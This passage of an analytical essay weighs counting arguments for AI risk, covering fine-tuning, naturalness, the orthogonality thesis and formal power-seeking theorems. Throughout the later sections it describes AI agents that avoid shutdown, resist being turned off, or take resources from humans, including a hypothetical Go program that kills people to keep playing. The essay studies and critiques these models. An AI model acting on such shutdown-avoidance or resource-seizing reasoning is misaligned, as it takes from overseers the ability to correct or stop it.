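- **Limit the range.** Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, cites proposals to exclude values beyond the Planck scale, where current theories stop being mathematically well defined. Colyvan and colleagues reply that the choice of range is arbitrary, and that it largely determines the answer. In Pruss's example, an upper limit of 100 would give the life-permitting window a probability of about 12 per cent.
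- **Use an uneven weighting.** *Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?* (2021) accepts the objection to uniform weightings but observes that, under other distributions, even an infinitely long interval can have almost no probability. This solves the mathematical problem, but someone must then justify the distribution. Colyvan and colleagues suggest that the observed value of a constant is at least as good evidence for a distribution concentrated around it as for a designer.
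- **Change the rules of probability.** Fumagalli points to systems that allow infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. These could make the wider window about 820 million times as likely as the narrow one, though both would still be infinitesimal.
- **Accept the strange result.** Pruss imagines a bomb that will explode somewhere in an infinite universe, with no bias towards any place. He argues that people on Earth needn't worry about it, even though standard probability theory can't represent their reasoning. He therefore accepts that the enormous window is evidence of design too. But then the discovery that life needs a *narrow* window adds nothing, and that discovery was what made the argument persuasive.

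*Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing* (2017) gives the broader reply that physicists need a normalisable weighting over a theory's constants to test the theory with Bayesian methods at all. This shows that the difficulty isn't unique to fine-tuning, but it doesn't supply the weighting.

Boltzmann's account of a gas in a box avoids the problem. The walls limit the molecules' positions and the fixed total energy limits their momenta, so the region of possible states has a finite volume.

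### Naturalness in particle physics

Particle physicists have used a related argument to decide where to look for new particles. Roughly, a theory is natural if it accounts for what we observe without very large or small dimensionless numbers, or nearly exact cancellations between large ones. The usual version of this criterion, due to Gerard 't Hooft, allows a small number if setting it to zero would make the theory more symmetrical.

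The mass of the Higgs boson is the best-known violation. In the standard theory, the square of the observed mass is the sum of a "bare" term and a correction from quantum effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning*, if the theory holds at energies up to the Planck scale, the two must cancel to roughly 34 decimal places to give the observed mass of about 125 GeV. If both terms were equally likely to have any value in a huge range, such a close match would be extremely unlikely. Supersymmetry, a theory that gives each known particle a heavier partner, removes the need for this coincidence because the partners' contributions cancel the large corrections. This works well only if the partners aren't too heavy, so many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to find them. It found the Higgs boson but no partners.

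The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2018), in *Screams for Explanation*, argues that the reasoning was unsound from the start because nobody has a probability distribution over the constants. Physicists typically assume a distribution with a width of about 1 and conclude that numbers near 1 are likely. If they assumed a width of 10⁻¹⁴, differences of about 10⁻¹⁴ would be typical. Objecting that such a narrow distribution is itself fine-tuned requires a probability distribution over probability distributions, and so on without end.

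Hossenfelder compares this to an old objection to the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun. Nearby stars should then appear to shift during the year, but astronomers saw no shift. If the Earth did move, the stars had to be very far away, which critics thought unnatural because they expected distances like those between the planets. Physicists now understand how stars formed and came to be so far apart, so the distances no longer seem unnatural.

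Naturalness has a poor record as a guide to discovery. Hossenfelder knows of only one prediction based on it, the charm quark, which physicists later found. She also lists three failures, including the Higgs mass. She grants that a more complicated natural explanation of that mass could still exist, so the LHC results don't refute naturalness outright. But they count against the simple versions that had guided expectations.

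Some of the replies give up the appeal to probability. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) agrees that the probabilistic reading is ill-defined but denies that this makes naturalness empty. *Lost in Math?* (2019), a review of Hossenfelder's book on the subject, distinguishes the claim that a value is probable from the claim that it doesn't depend on the details of unknown physics at higher energies. Hossenfelder accepts that the Higgs mass is sensitive to such details, but she asks why a theory without that sensitivity should be more likely to be true.

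*Precise interpretations of traditional fine-tuning measures* (2024) offers a partial answer by giving a Bayesian meaning to Δ, a standard measure of sensitivity. Under certain assumptions, 1/Δ can be read as a model's probability after the observation, so a Δ of 100 corresponds to 1 per cent. One assumption is that the model and its rival started out equally probable, and Hossenfelder had already objected that Bayesian methods merely move the arbitrary choice into such starting probabilities. *The Generative Programs Framework* (2023) takes a middle position, treating fine-tuning as a subjective heuristic that can help physicists decide what to investigate. That would justify some searches for new particles, but not confidence that they would succeed.

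### Could a count of AI goals work like the count for gases?

Boltzmann's argument had a measure tied to the way molecules move, an overwhelming majority under that measure, and predictions that people could test on real gases. No current weighting over AI goals has all three. We can at least define a normalisable weighting when the list of outcomes is finite, because we can rescale any utility function to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the agent's choices.

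The measure is a bigger problem. Uniform and symmetric weightings treat outcomes alike and aren't based on how training changes a neural network. A better measure would be modeled on the physics of a coin toss. *Typicality in the foundations of statistical physics and Born's rule* (2019) explains that the laws of motion determine whether each starting state leads to heads or tails, so the even odds come from the volume of starting states that lead to each result. Developers usually set a network's initial parameters at random, from a distribution they know. We could define the weight of a goal as the share of these random starts that training turns into a system with that goal. But this would require a reliable way to identify a trained system's final goals, which researchers don't have. The weights would also change whenever developers changed the training data or the rewards.

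The majorities are also far smaller than they look. Suppose one outcome lies behind the left door and a million lie behind the right. If each outcome's utility is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, the left door is best for only about one goal in a million. Training can overcome much larger majorities than this. A system that guesses at random has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of answering 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, which is also the probability of finding all 100 molecules in the left half of the box. A trained system can easily answer all 100 correctly if the questions are simple enough.

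To check a weighting by experiment, researchers would have to train many systems, find out what goal each one pursues, and compare the results with the predicted shares. They could attempt this now with small systems whose goals are fairly easy to infer from behaviour. A match would support the weighting for that kind of training, but applying it to much more capable systems would require further argument that their training selects goals in a similar way.

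## Does the orthogonality thesis say anything about most minds?

The orthogonality thesis can look like a way to supply the weighting that counting arguments lack. If intelligence and goals are unrelated, and goals come in endless variety, then perhaps most highly intelligent minds want something alien to us. This reasoning runs together three claims:

- *Possibility.* High intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.
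- *Independence.* Greater intelligence does not push an agent's goals in a good direction.
- *Majority.* Most highly intelligent minds would have goals alien to ours.

Bostrom states only the possibility claim, that intelligence of almost any degree "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". He introduces it by describing intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". These are the axes of a graph on which each point is a logically possible agent. A reader could take "orthogonal" to mean independent, since statisticians sometimes use the word for uncorrelated variables, but the graph doesn't show how common each combination is. Similarly, every combination of latitude and longitude is a real place on Earth, but we can't infer from this where people live.

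*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses some advocates of work on AI risk of defending the mere possibility of unfriendly AI, which is hard to deny, and then treating it as likely. The most ambitious version of their claim is that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation, and that alignment is therefore extremely unlikely.

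### Four workshops

An example shows why the inference fails. Suppose four workshops each build 1,000 highly intelligent AIs and 1,000 less intelligent ones, and every goal is either good or bad for people.

| Workshop | Bad goals among the less intelligent | Bad goals among the highly intelligent | Does independence hold? | Are most of the highly intelligent AIs' goals bad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
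| A | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| B | 999 | 999 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 999 | 800 | No | Yes |
| D | 500 | 1 | No | No |

Every workshop makes at least one highly intelligent AI with a good goal and at least one with a bad goal, so the possibility claim is true in all four. But if we pick a highly intelligent AI at random, the probability that its goal is bad is 0.1 per cent in workshops A and D, 80 per cent in C and 99.9 per cent in B. In larger workshops, this probability could be as close to 0 or 100 per cent as we like.

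Independence also doesn't show whether most of the AIs have bad goals. It holds in both A and B, because it implies only that bad goals are equally common at both levels of intelligence. In workshop C, intelligence does improve goals, but not enough to make most of them good. To find out which workshop we are in, we would have to look at how it builds its AIs. Counting all possible minds would help only if the workshop picked minds in roughly the same proportions as the count, which is the sampling premise again.

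### The space of possible minds

The claim about most minds comes more from the picture of a space of possible minds than from Bostrom's thesis. Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014) cites Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". Yampolskiy treats minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many, so "most minds" needs a weighting, just as "most goals" does.

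The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the best-known version of the picture in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. Humans are again a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much. Around the dot lie larger regions of transhuman and posthuman minds, and beyond those are all other possible minds. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. Yudkowsky therefore calls "What will Artificial Intelligences be like?" a trick question. He compares the term "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck, because it covers so many different things.

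Yudkowsky mainly warns against generalising over the whole space of possible minds. Among minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, he writes, a claim about *all* of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that *at least one* has some property has as many chances to be true. This gives us reason to distrust claims about "all" or "none", but it doesn't support claims about "most", which a single counterexample can't refute. He also doesn't assign a probability to any kind of goal. He recommends asking what a mind's particular makeup causes it to do, and anyone who predicts hostile AI from his diagram alone hasn't done this.

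A related wiki entry on "mind design space" does involve probability. Zack M. Davis wrote it in October 2009, according to the edit history on LessWrong. According to the version on the Alignment Forum, we can be confident that a random human has emotions such as anger and senses such as sight, but we can't expect these of "a random alien or AI". A random human is drawn from the billions of people who exist, but there is no comparable population of AIs to draw from, only whatever developers choose to build. The entry is right that we shouldn't assume an AI will have human traits, but it doesn't follow that the AI will probably lack them.

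The size of the space doesn't even establish the possibility claim. A sceptic in Arbital's *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal* compares the argument to claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers. No integer does, and a theorem might likewise show that great cognitive power restricts an agent's goals. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a longer entry in favour of the thesis, similarly concedes that a vast space may contain a mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5, but that this mind might be weak or defective. For anyone who finds a love of paperclips equally strange, the size of the space supports only an "ultraweak" version of orthogonality.

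### Armstrong's defence

Armstrong gives a better argument for the possibility claim in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He admits that the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe couldn't function. He sets such goals aside and defends the claim that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any other goal. He also says he won't try to show that intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense", so he doesn't argue that the two are independent.

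Armstrong argues mainly by showing how much someone must believe to deny the thesis. Suppose no efficient agent could have some goal G. Then a society that badly wanted to build an efficient agent with that goal would fail even with a million years and enormous resources. No form of training or evolution could produce one either. The society couldn't even pursue G effectively itself, which Armstrong thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature.

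For superintelligent AI, Armstrong adds an argument from "Oracles", systems that accurately answer questions about the consequences of actions. If people could build an Oracle, they could attach it to a human-level AI with goal G. That AI would ask what each option leads to and take the best one, so the pair would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. He also considers the objection that every superintelligence people design will converge on a few goals, and answers that designers who saw this coming would do all they could to prevent it. He concedes that his arguments work less well against the weaker view that a superintelligence cannot have goals from some large categories.

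All of this supports a claim about what is possible, and for agents that people could build, he says he has made the thesis more likely but has not proved it. He comes closest to the majority claim when he asks why designers who miss their target should all end up with the same few goals rather than a wide range of them, but he doesn't pursue the point. He expects developers' actual methods to focus on "a narrow target in the space of goals". For them, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone won't guarantee good goals.

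### Would a general intelligence question its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the usual argument for risk relies on two different notions of intelligence. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The first premise requires *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to consider a task in its wider setting. A chess program that considers nothing beyond the board won't take over the world. The second requires *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. The conclusion doesn't follow if "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, and they argue that one of the premises is false if it keeps the same meaning throughout.

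Müller and Cannon give the example of "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. In the feared scenario, this system works out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. For this to happen, it must never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that some goals are better than others. They see no principled reason why its thinking would stop before it reached those conclusions.

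Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that the system could have all of these thoughts and still not care. A system whose only final goal is to win at Go has no motive to adopt a different goal, because doing so would lead to fewer wins. If Dung is right, both premises can use the same broad notion of intelligence, one that includes expertise in ethics.

Müller and Cannon anticipate this reply and ask whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation. Many philosophers doubt it. According to a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 41 per cent of specialists in metaethics accept or lean towards internalism. On a strong version of that view, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. Dung answers that internalism concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Suppose an AI writes excellent ethics papers and then turns everyone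 into paperclips. A strong internalist will conclude that it never made genuine moral judgements, but the AI would be just as dangerous.

Müller and Cannon object to the possibility claim, but their evidence counts against independence. They point out that humans *sometimes* reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, which could make good goals more common among intelligent agents without making bad ones impossible. Dung draws the same distinction when discussing the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other. If they do, a superintelligence might very likely be moral, as in workshop D. Dung notes that this conflicts with the spirit of Bostrom's thesis but not its wording. Müller and Cannon don't estimate how common bad goals would be, and they accept that a highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence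 could do great damage if people design or use it badly.

### Petersen on learning a goal

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, also challenges independence, but starts from how an AI would get a complicated goal. Programmers can't write such a goal out in advance. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that will never hold paper because the AI has used up all the paper. So the AI must learn what its final goal is. But learning requires a standard of success, and any such standard would seem to be the real final goal. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard, meaning how well the AI's possible goals, plans and beliefs fit together. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide learning but too formal to be a goal itself.

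A coherent agent has to cooperate with its own future selves. Software can copy and split itself, so its future selves aren't sharply distinct from its descendants, and it has to cooperate with a continuing chain of agents that share its aim. Petersen argues that this chain also extends back to the human designers. An AI in the chain will therefore ask why its designers wanted paperclips and aim to make useful ones. The designers' goals aren't sharply distinct from other people's either, so the AI ends up looking for a coherent policy that takes account of everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this search is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

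Dung's reply to Müller and Cannon assumes an AI that already has a settled goal to protect, so it doesn't answer this argument. The backward step is more doubtful. The designers' wishes are evidence about what they meant, but the AI will act on that evidence only if its standard for learning requires it to aim at what they meant. Coherence doesn't obviously require this. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering.

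Petersen gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He exempts AIs with goals simple enough to program directly, so his argument still allows that an unethical superintelligence is possible. The probability of a bad goal could be lower than the remaining 70 per cent, because developers might succeed in making an AI ethical even if ethics isn't automatic. It would be 35 per cent if they succeeded in half of those cases, and 7 per cent if they succeeded in nine out of ten. Petersen bases his estimate on premises about how an AI acquires its goals, not on a count of possible minds.

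### From possibility to a forecast

Dung notes that developers can train a system to do very well on more or less any reward function, including silly ones, so skill doesn't seem to depend on what they reward. But a trained system's goal may differ from its reward function, as it did for the system that hoarded shields. Dung also leaves open whether many different reward functions could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence, and he adds that we can't infer from the thesis how hard it is to build AI with good goals. His case for a significant risk also needs the assumptions that superintelligence will probably exist and that giving it harmless goals is very difficult, both of which he calls strong.

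Arbital proposes that the development methods within human reach are varied enough to produce both AIs that share our values and AIs that don't, a premise it calls "implementation dependence". This premise is more about engineering than the original thesis is, but it is still a claim about what is possible, and it is true in all four workshops.

If the possibility claim is false, that might not be good news, because the impossible combination could be high intelligence with a good goal. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the Arbital entry, thinks 99 per cent confidence in orthogonality is far too high. But he finds it much more likely that a powerful AI couldn't stably have human values than that it couldn't want paperclips. One of his worries is that only goals defined directly over an AI's sensory data would stay stable as it retrained itself.

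Bostrom suggests two ways to predict a superintelligence's final goals, and both depend on how it was made. If its designers are competent, we can ask what goal they want it to have. If they copied it from a person's brain, it may inherit that person's motives. His third method, instrumental convergence, predicts the means an agent will use rather than its final goals.

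## What do the theorems about most reward functions prove?

Instrumental convergence is the part of the case for AI risk that researchers have tried hardest to prove mathematically. In the best-known result, Turner and colleagues showed that under most reward functions, an optimal agent keeps its options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. Later papers extended this to agents that are not optimal and to goals that fit an agent's training. The proofs hold under their stated conditions, so what they imply about real AI depends on those conditions and on what "most" means in each theorem.

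### A small world with a shutdown state

Turner and colleagues use Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of moving to each state when the agent takes a given action in its current state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent receives a state's reward at every time step it spends there.

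A policy specifies which action to take in each state. We compare policies by adding up the rewards each one brings, discounted so that later rewards count for less. At a discount rate of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step from now and 0.81 two steps from now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. A higher discount rate means a more patient agent. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted total from any state.

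The paper's main example has a starting point, a shutdown state and two rooms. The agent can shut down, go left or go right, and can't go back. If it shuts down, it stays there forever and keeps collecting that state's reward. Each room has an entrance and two inner states. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either inner state indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one of them and must leave the other immediately.

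This description leaves out what the agent wants. Turner and colleagues keep the layout fixed and vary the reward function.

### How the theorems define power

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state *s* and a discount rate γ, the formula is:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the discounted total reward that an optimal policy collects starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. The formula subtracts the present reward because the agent can no longer affect it, then averages over reward functions, weighted by some probability distribution. The factor in front turns the total into something like a reward per step, because otherwise it could grow without limit as γ approached 1.

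Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and γ is 0.9. An agent that has shut down collects the same reward *R* forever, for a total of 10*R*. Subtracting the present reward leaves 9*R*, and multiplying by 1/9 gives *R*, which averages 1/2, so the shutdown state's power is 1/2. An agent in one of the right-hand room's two inner states can spend every later step in whichever of them has the higher reward. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so that is the state's power. The inner state where the agent can stay in the left-hand room has a power of about 0.59, because the agent can collect the other state's reward only every second step.

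These figures depend on the distribution. If the distribution puts all its weight on a reward function that gives reward only for being shut down, the shutdown state has the greatest possible power. The formula also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore offer a second version, which averages over the policies an agent would actually come up with. By that measure, an agent can gain power just by learning how its surroundings work.

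### Two theorems and a definition of "most"

Because power depends on the distribution, the theorems compare states across orbits. An orbit contains every version of a reward function you can get by swapping its values among the states. State *s* beats state *t* "for most reward functions" if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour *s* as favour *t*. Members that favour neither don't count.

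This definition allows ties, so "most" can mean exactly half. But the theorems also show that if *s* offers a worthwhile option with no counterpart at *t*, the reverse claim is false, so *s* has a strict majority in at least one orbit.

The theorem about states proves that if the options at *s* contain a relabelled copy of the options at *t*, then *s* has at least as much power as *t* for most reward functions, whatever the discount rate. An option here is a record of how often the agent would visit each state under a particular policy, with later visits discounted. In the example, we can relabel the left-hand room's states as their counterparts on the right. Anything an agent could do in the left-hand room then corresponds to something it could do in the right-hand room, where it could also settle in the other inner state.

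The proof works by pairing reward functions. Suppose a reward function gives a reward of 1 in both inner states of the left-hand room and 0 everywhere else, so the left is the better place to be. If we swap the reward of each left-hand state with that of its right-hand counterpart, the right becomes better. The same swap turns every reward function that favours the left into one that favours the right, and no two of them turn into the same one. So within an orbit, the reward functions that favour the left can't outnumber those that favour the right.

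The theorem about actions is similar. Suppose the options that follow one action contain a relabelled copy of the options that follow another, and the agent can reach the states involved only by taking one of these actions now. Then the action that leads to more options is optimal for most reward functions, meaning it wins at least half of the contests in every orbit. This is why going right beats going left in the example.

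This doesn't follow from the theorem about states, because gaining power can be a detour. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment with independent uniform rewards, in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The action that leads to the less powerful state is twice as likely to be optimal. This is possible because power measures how well the agent can do on average, while an action only has to be better than the alternatives, by any margin, to be optimal.

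The theorems also cover uncertainty about the reward function. If an observer believes that every state's reward comes independently from the same distribution, swapping the states doesn't change those beliefs. Their orbit therefore has only one member, and the theorem's conclusion must hold for that member. Under these beliefs, the action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal as the other. The theorem doesn't show that anyone *should* hold these beliefs about an AI, which would require the sampling premise.

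### Shutdown and the other places an agent could end up

Exact copies are hard to find outside small examples. To cover more realistic environments, Turner and colleagues also consider a discount rate of 1, at which an agent cares only about its long-run average reward, and therefore only about where it ends up.

Suppose the agent can end up in the shutdown state or in one of two others, A and B, and will then stay there forever. The rewards for the three states are 10, 5 and 0, in some order. This is the earlier choice between two doors, with shutdown behind the left one and A and B behind the right. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal in four of the six possible orders.

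With *n* other end states and *n* + 1 different rewards, each end state has the highest reward in one out of every *n* + 1 permutations, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in *n*/(*n* + 1) of them. This is two-thirds when *n* is 2, 90 per cent when *n* is 9, and 99.9 per cent when *n* is 999. In some environments *n* can be large. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost ends the game on a single final screen, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of other end states. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's usual scoring.

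Turner and colleagues' theorem shows only that the direction leading to more options is better for a majority of reward functions. They conjectured that a direction leading to 500 times as many options as another is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions, and a later paper proved this.

The count would give the same result for any other end state. If there are 1,000 end states, each is best in only 0.1 per cent of permutations, so most reward functions also make it optimal not to end up in A. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle forever in the middle of a room. Most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else, but the robot may still stop there on its way. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave it, so if it is optimal to end up somewhere else, the agent has to avoid shutdown completely.

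The paper goes on to conjecture that very patient optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of any other agents around them. It doesn't prove this, and it leaves open the formal question of when seeking power, as the paper defines it, takes power away from others. It also cautions that its results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that similar results hold under a much weaker condition than optimality. Such results can therefore be relevant to trained AI systems, which are rarely optimal.

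The theorems concern decision rules with adjustable settings, such as the utilities of the outcomes. Suppose we divide the outcomes into a set A and a larger set B. A rule is retargetable from A to B if some way of swapping its settings turns every case in which it favours A into one in which it favours B. If there are *n* such swaps, and different swaps never lead to the same settings, then in every orbit the settings that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least *n* to one. So at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of each orbit favours B or is neutral.

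Many rules meet this condition. Take the shutdown example again, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0:

- An agent that picks the outcome with the *lowest* utility shuts down only if shutdown has the 0. It avoids shutdown in four permutations out of six, just as an optimal agent does.
- A "Boltzmann-rational" agent usually picks the best outcome but sometimes picks a worse one. At the setting used in the paper, it has a 99.3 per cent chance of shutting down when shutdown has the 10, and a chance of less than 1 per cent otherwise. It therefore also favours avoiding shutdown in four permutations out of six.
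- A satisficer picks at random from the outcomes that are good enough. If the threshold is 3, it always avoids shutdown when shutdown has the 0. In the other four permutations, shutdown and one other outcome are both good enough, so it is equally likely to pick either.

The satisficer shows that "most" can be a weak requirement. Only two of the six permutations favour avoiding shutdown, but none favours shutdown, so the condition holds. An agent that ignores its utilities and picks an outcome at random also meets the condition, since it avoids shutdown two-thirds of the time. It has no use for power, so the result here comes only from the number of outcomes. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that picks shutdown whatever its settings are, because that rule is not retargetable.

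### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply their theorem to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The game is hard for AI systems because rewards are rare.

At the start, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. If we attach rewards to these five actions and swap them around, going down is best in only one permutation out of five, so most reward functions favour some other action. Suppose every action except going down leads to death. If we attach the rewards to outcomes instead, most reward functions favour going down, because the player can reach many more outcomes alive than dead. Whether most reward functions favour going down therefore depends on whether we swap rewards between actions or between outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider a system that is retargetable only over actions less worrying, but also less useful.

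They then ask whether an agent will have left the first room after 1,000 steps. The game has many more possible screens outside that room than inside it, because a player who leaves can see other rooms and collect more combinations of items. An agent that chooses its final screen to maximise reward will therefore leave the room under most reward functions.

Trained agents are more complicated because they can only pursue rewards that they come across during training. Suppose an agent gets a certain reward for each key, sword, torch or amulet it has at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm published in 2015, explores too little to get out of the first room whatever values these items have, so it isn't retargetable in this sense. Now suppose a better algorithm can explore the next three rooms, one of which contains a sword. If it trains an agent that stays in the first room for the key, swapping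 the values of the key and the sword will produce an agent that leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, to be more retargetable still.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" speculates that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and that sufficiently advanced methods will produce agents that seek power under most reward functions. But a more retargetable method also gives developers more control. The paper notes that if an agent gets a reward of 1 for staying where it starts and 0 anywhere else, any reasonable training method will teach it to stay put. Developers can choose a reward function like this even if such functions are a tiny minority.

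### Counting only the goals that fit training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) count only the reward functions for which an agent's behaviour in training was optimal, which they call the "training-compatible goal set". This excludes the many possible reward functions that would not have led to that behaviour.

Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. The training-compatible set therefore includes reward functions that reward reaching the coin and others that reward reaching the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

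Krakovna and Kramar then imagine that a trained agent finds itself in a new situation, where it can either shut down or do something else. It has never visited the shutdown state or any other state that it can now reach. Swapping the rewards of these states makes no difference to the rewards it received in training, so the new reward function is still in the training-compatible set. (This assumes that the agent couldn't have reached these states during training. Otherwise, a very high reward for one of them could mean that its behaviour in training wasn't optimal after all.)

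In this model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. Suppose it can reach one of these "recurrent" states in three steps and then stay there. At a discount rate of 0.9, its visits to that state are worth 8.1 times as much as a single visit on the next step. Shutdown can then be optimal only if its reward is at least 8.1 times that of the recurrent state. If we swap the two rewards, avoiding shutdown becomes optimal. The swap doesn't guarantee this if the agent discounts future rewards more heavily. At a discount rate of 0.5, the visits are worth only half as much as a single visit on the next step, so shutdown could be optimal both before and after the swap.

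If the argument works for *n* recurrent states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals, counted within orbits. The paper assumes that training picks one of these goals uniformly at random, and concludes that the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

The result also requires that no reward is negative. Suppose that shutdown has a reward of −0.5, the recurrent state has a reward of −0.1, and the states on the way there have a reward of 0. Staying on is then worth −0.81 in total, so the agent prefers to shut down, even though the shutdown state has a lower reward than the recurrent state. Adding the same number to every reward can therefore reverse the agent's choice. This can't happen in Turner and colleagues' model, because an agent that shuts down there keeps collecting a reward forever.

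Another difficulty is that the count treats each unvisited state as having a separate reward, which we can swap with any other. But in new states, the CoinRun agent kept doing what it had learned to do, which was to run to the end of the level. If systems generalise in this way, their training affects how they value states they haven't visited, and the swapped versions of a goal may be much less likely than the original. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that has already visited the shutdown state in training, for example because its developers taught it to accept shutdown.

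### An earlier model of resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, previously modelled the pursuit of resources without counting goals. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, in each of which the agent can act. The actions available to it depend on its resources, such as energy, matter or technology. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the final state of each region.

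Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, meaning its utility is the same whatever happens there. The agent may still gain from using that region if it offers a "cheap lunch", which is a way of gaining resources without permanently using any up. Building solar panels is an example, because they eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. If the agent has enough spare resources to start, it can take the cheap lunch and still do everything it had planned elsewhere. It therefore does at least as well as before, and it does better if the extra resources let it improve a region it cares about.

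Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that powerful agents will have an incentive to reshape the places where humans live, unless the agents' utility functions assign intrinsic value to those places. They argue that even then the places are not necessarily safe. In their model, agents trade and cooperate only as long as this gains them more than taking resources by force or other means.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes the paper as being about strategies that tend to be useful for "most possible ends". But the argument about cheap lunches applies to any goal that leaves an agent indifferent to a region, however common or rare such goals are. If we drew an agent's utilities for the states of a region independently and uniformly, the probability that they would all be equal, making the agent indifferent, is zero. The argument is more convincing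 as a warning about agents whose developers gave them a goal that leaves out most of the world, such as making paperclips.

### What each result assumes

- Turner and colleagues assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent can fully observe its state, and that it follows an optimal policy. The environment must contain the relevant relabelled copies. The broader result about shutdown also requires that the agent cares only about its long-run average reward.
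- Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality, but the agent's decision rule must be retargetable. The allowed settings must also include the swapped versions.
- Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal in training, and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set. States and actions are finite, rewards are never negative, and the discount rate is high. From the new situation, the agent can't reach any state that it visited in training.
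- Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that everything in the model is finite, that utilities add up across regions, that regions affect each other only through the agent's resources, and that the agent always finds the best strategy. They admit that separate regions are not entirely realistic, because real physics has no such boundaries.

None of these results models how training gives an agent its goal. Turner and colleagues start with a reward function, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares start with a utility function. Turner and Tadepalli do consider training, but as a process that turns a reward function into behaviour. They suggest that different rewards would give an agent different internal goals, but call this speculation. In a footnote, they say they use "reward function" loosely when they imply that it describes a trained agent's goals. Turner was already arguing in 2022 that capable training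 methods don't necessarily produce agents that try to maximise reward.

Krakovna and Kramar come closest, since they consider which goals are compatible with training. However, they assume that the agent's goal is chosen at random from that set, and their conclusion depends on this assumption. Suppose there are nine suitable recurrent states, and goals favouring avoidance outnumber goals favouring shutdown by exactly nine to one. If training is equally likely to produce each goal, 90 per cent of trained agents will avoid shutdown. If it is 81 times as likely to produce any given goal that favours shutdown, 90 per cent will accept it. The theorem holds in both cases, so we would have to study the training process to find out which one applies.

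Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects more generally that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about how it will act on the values it has. Turner and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem, noting that some reward functions in an orbit may be more likely than others because designers usually try to specify a good one. They replied that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may well be true, but their theorems don't address how hard the designers' task is.

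## Which conclusions hold under every reasonable weighting of goals?

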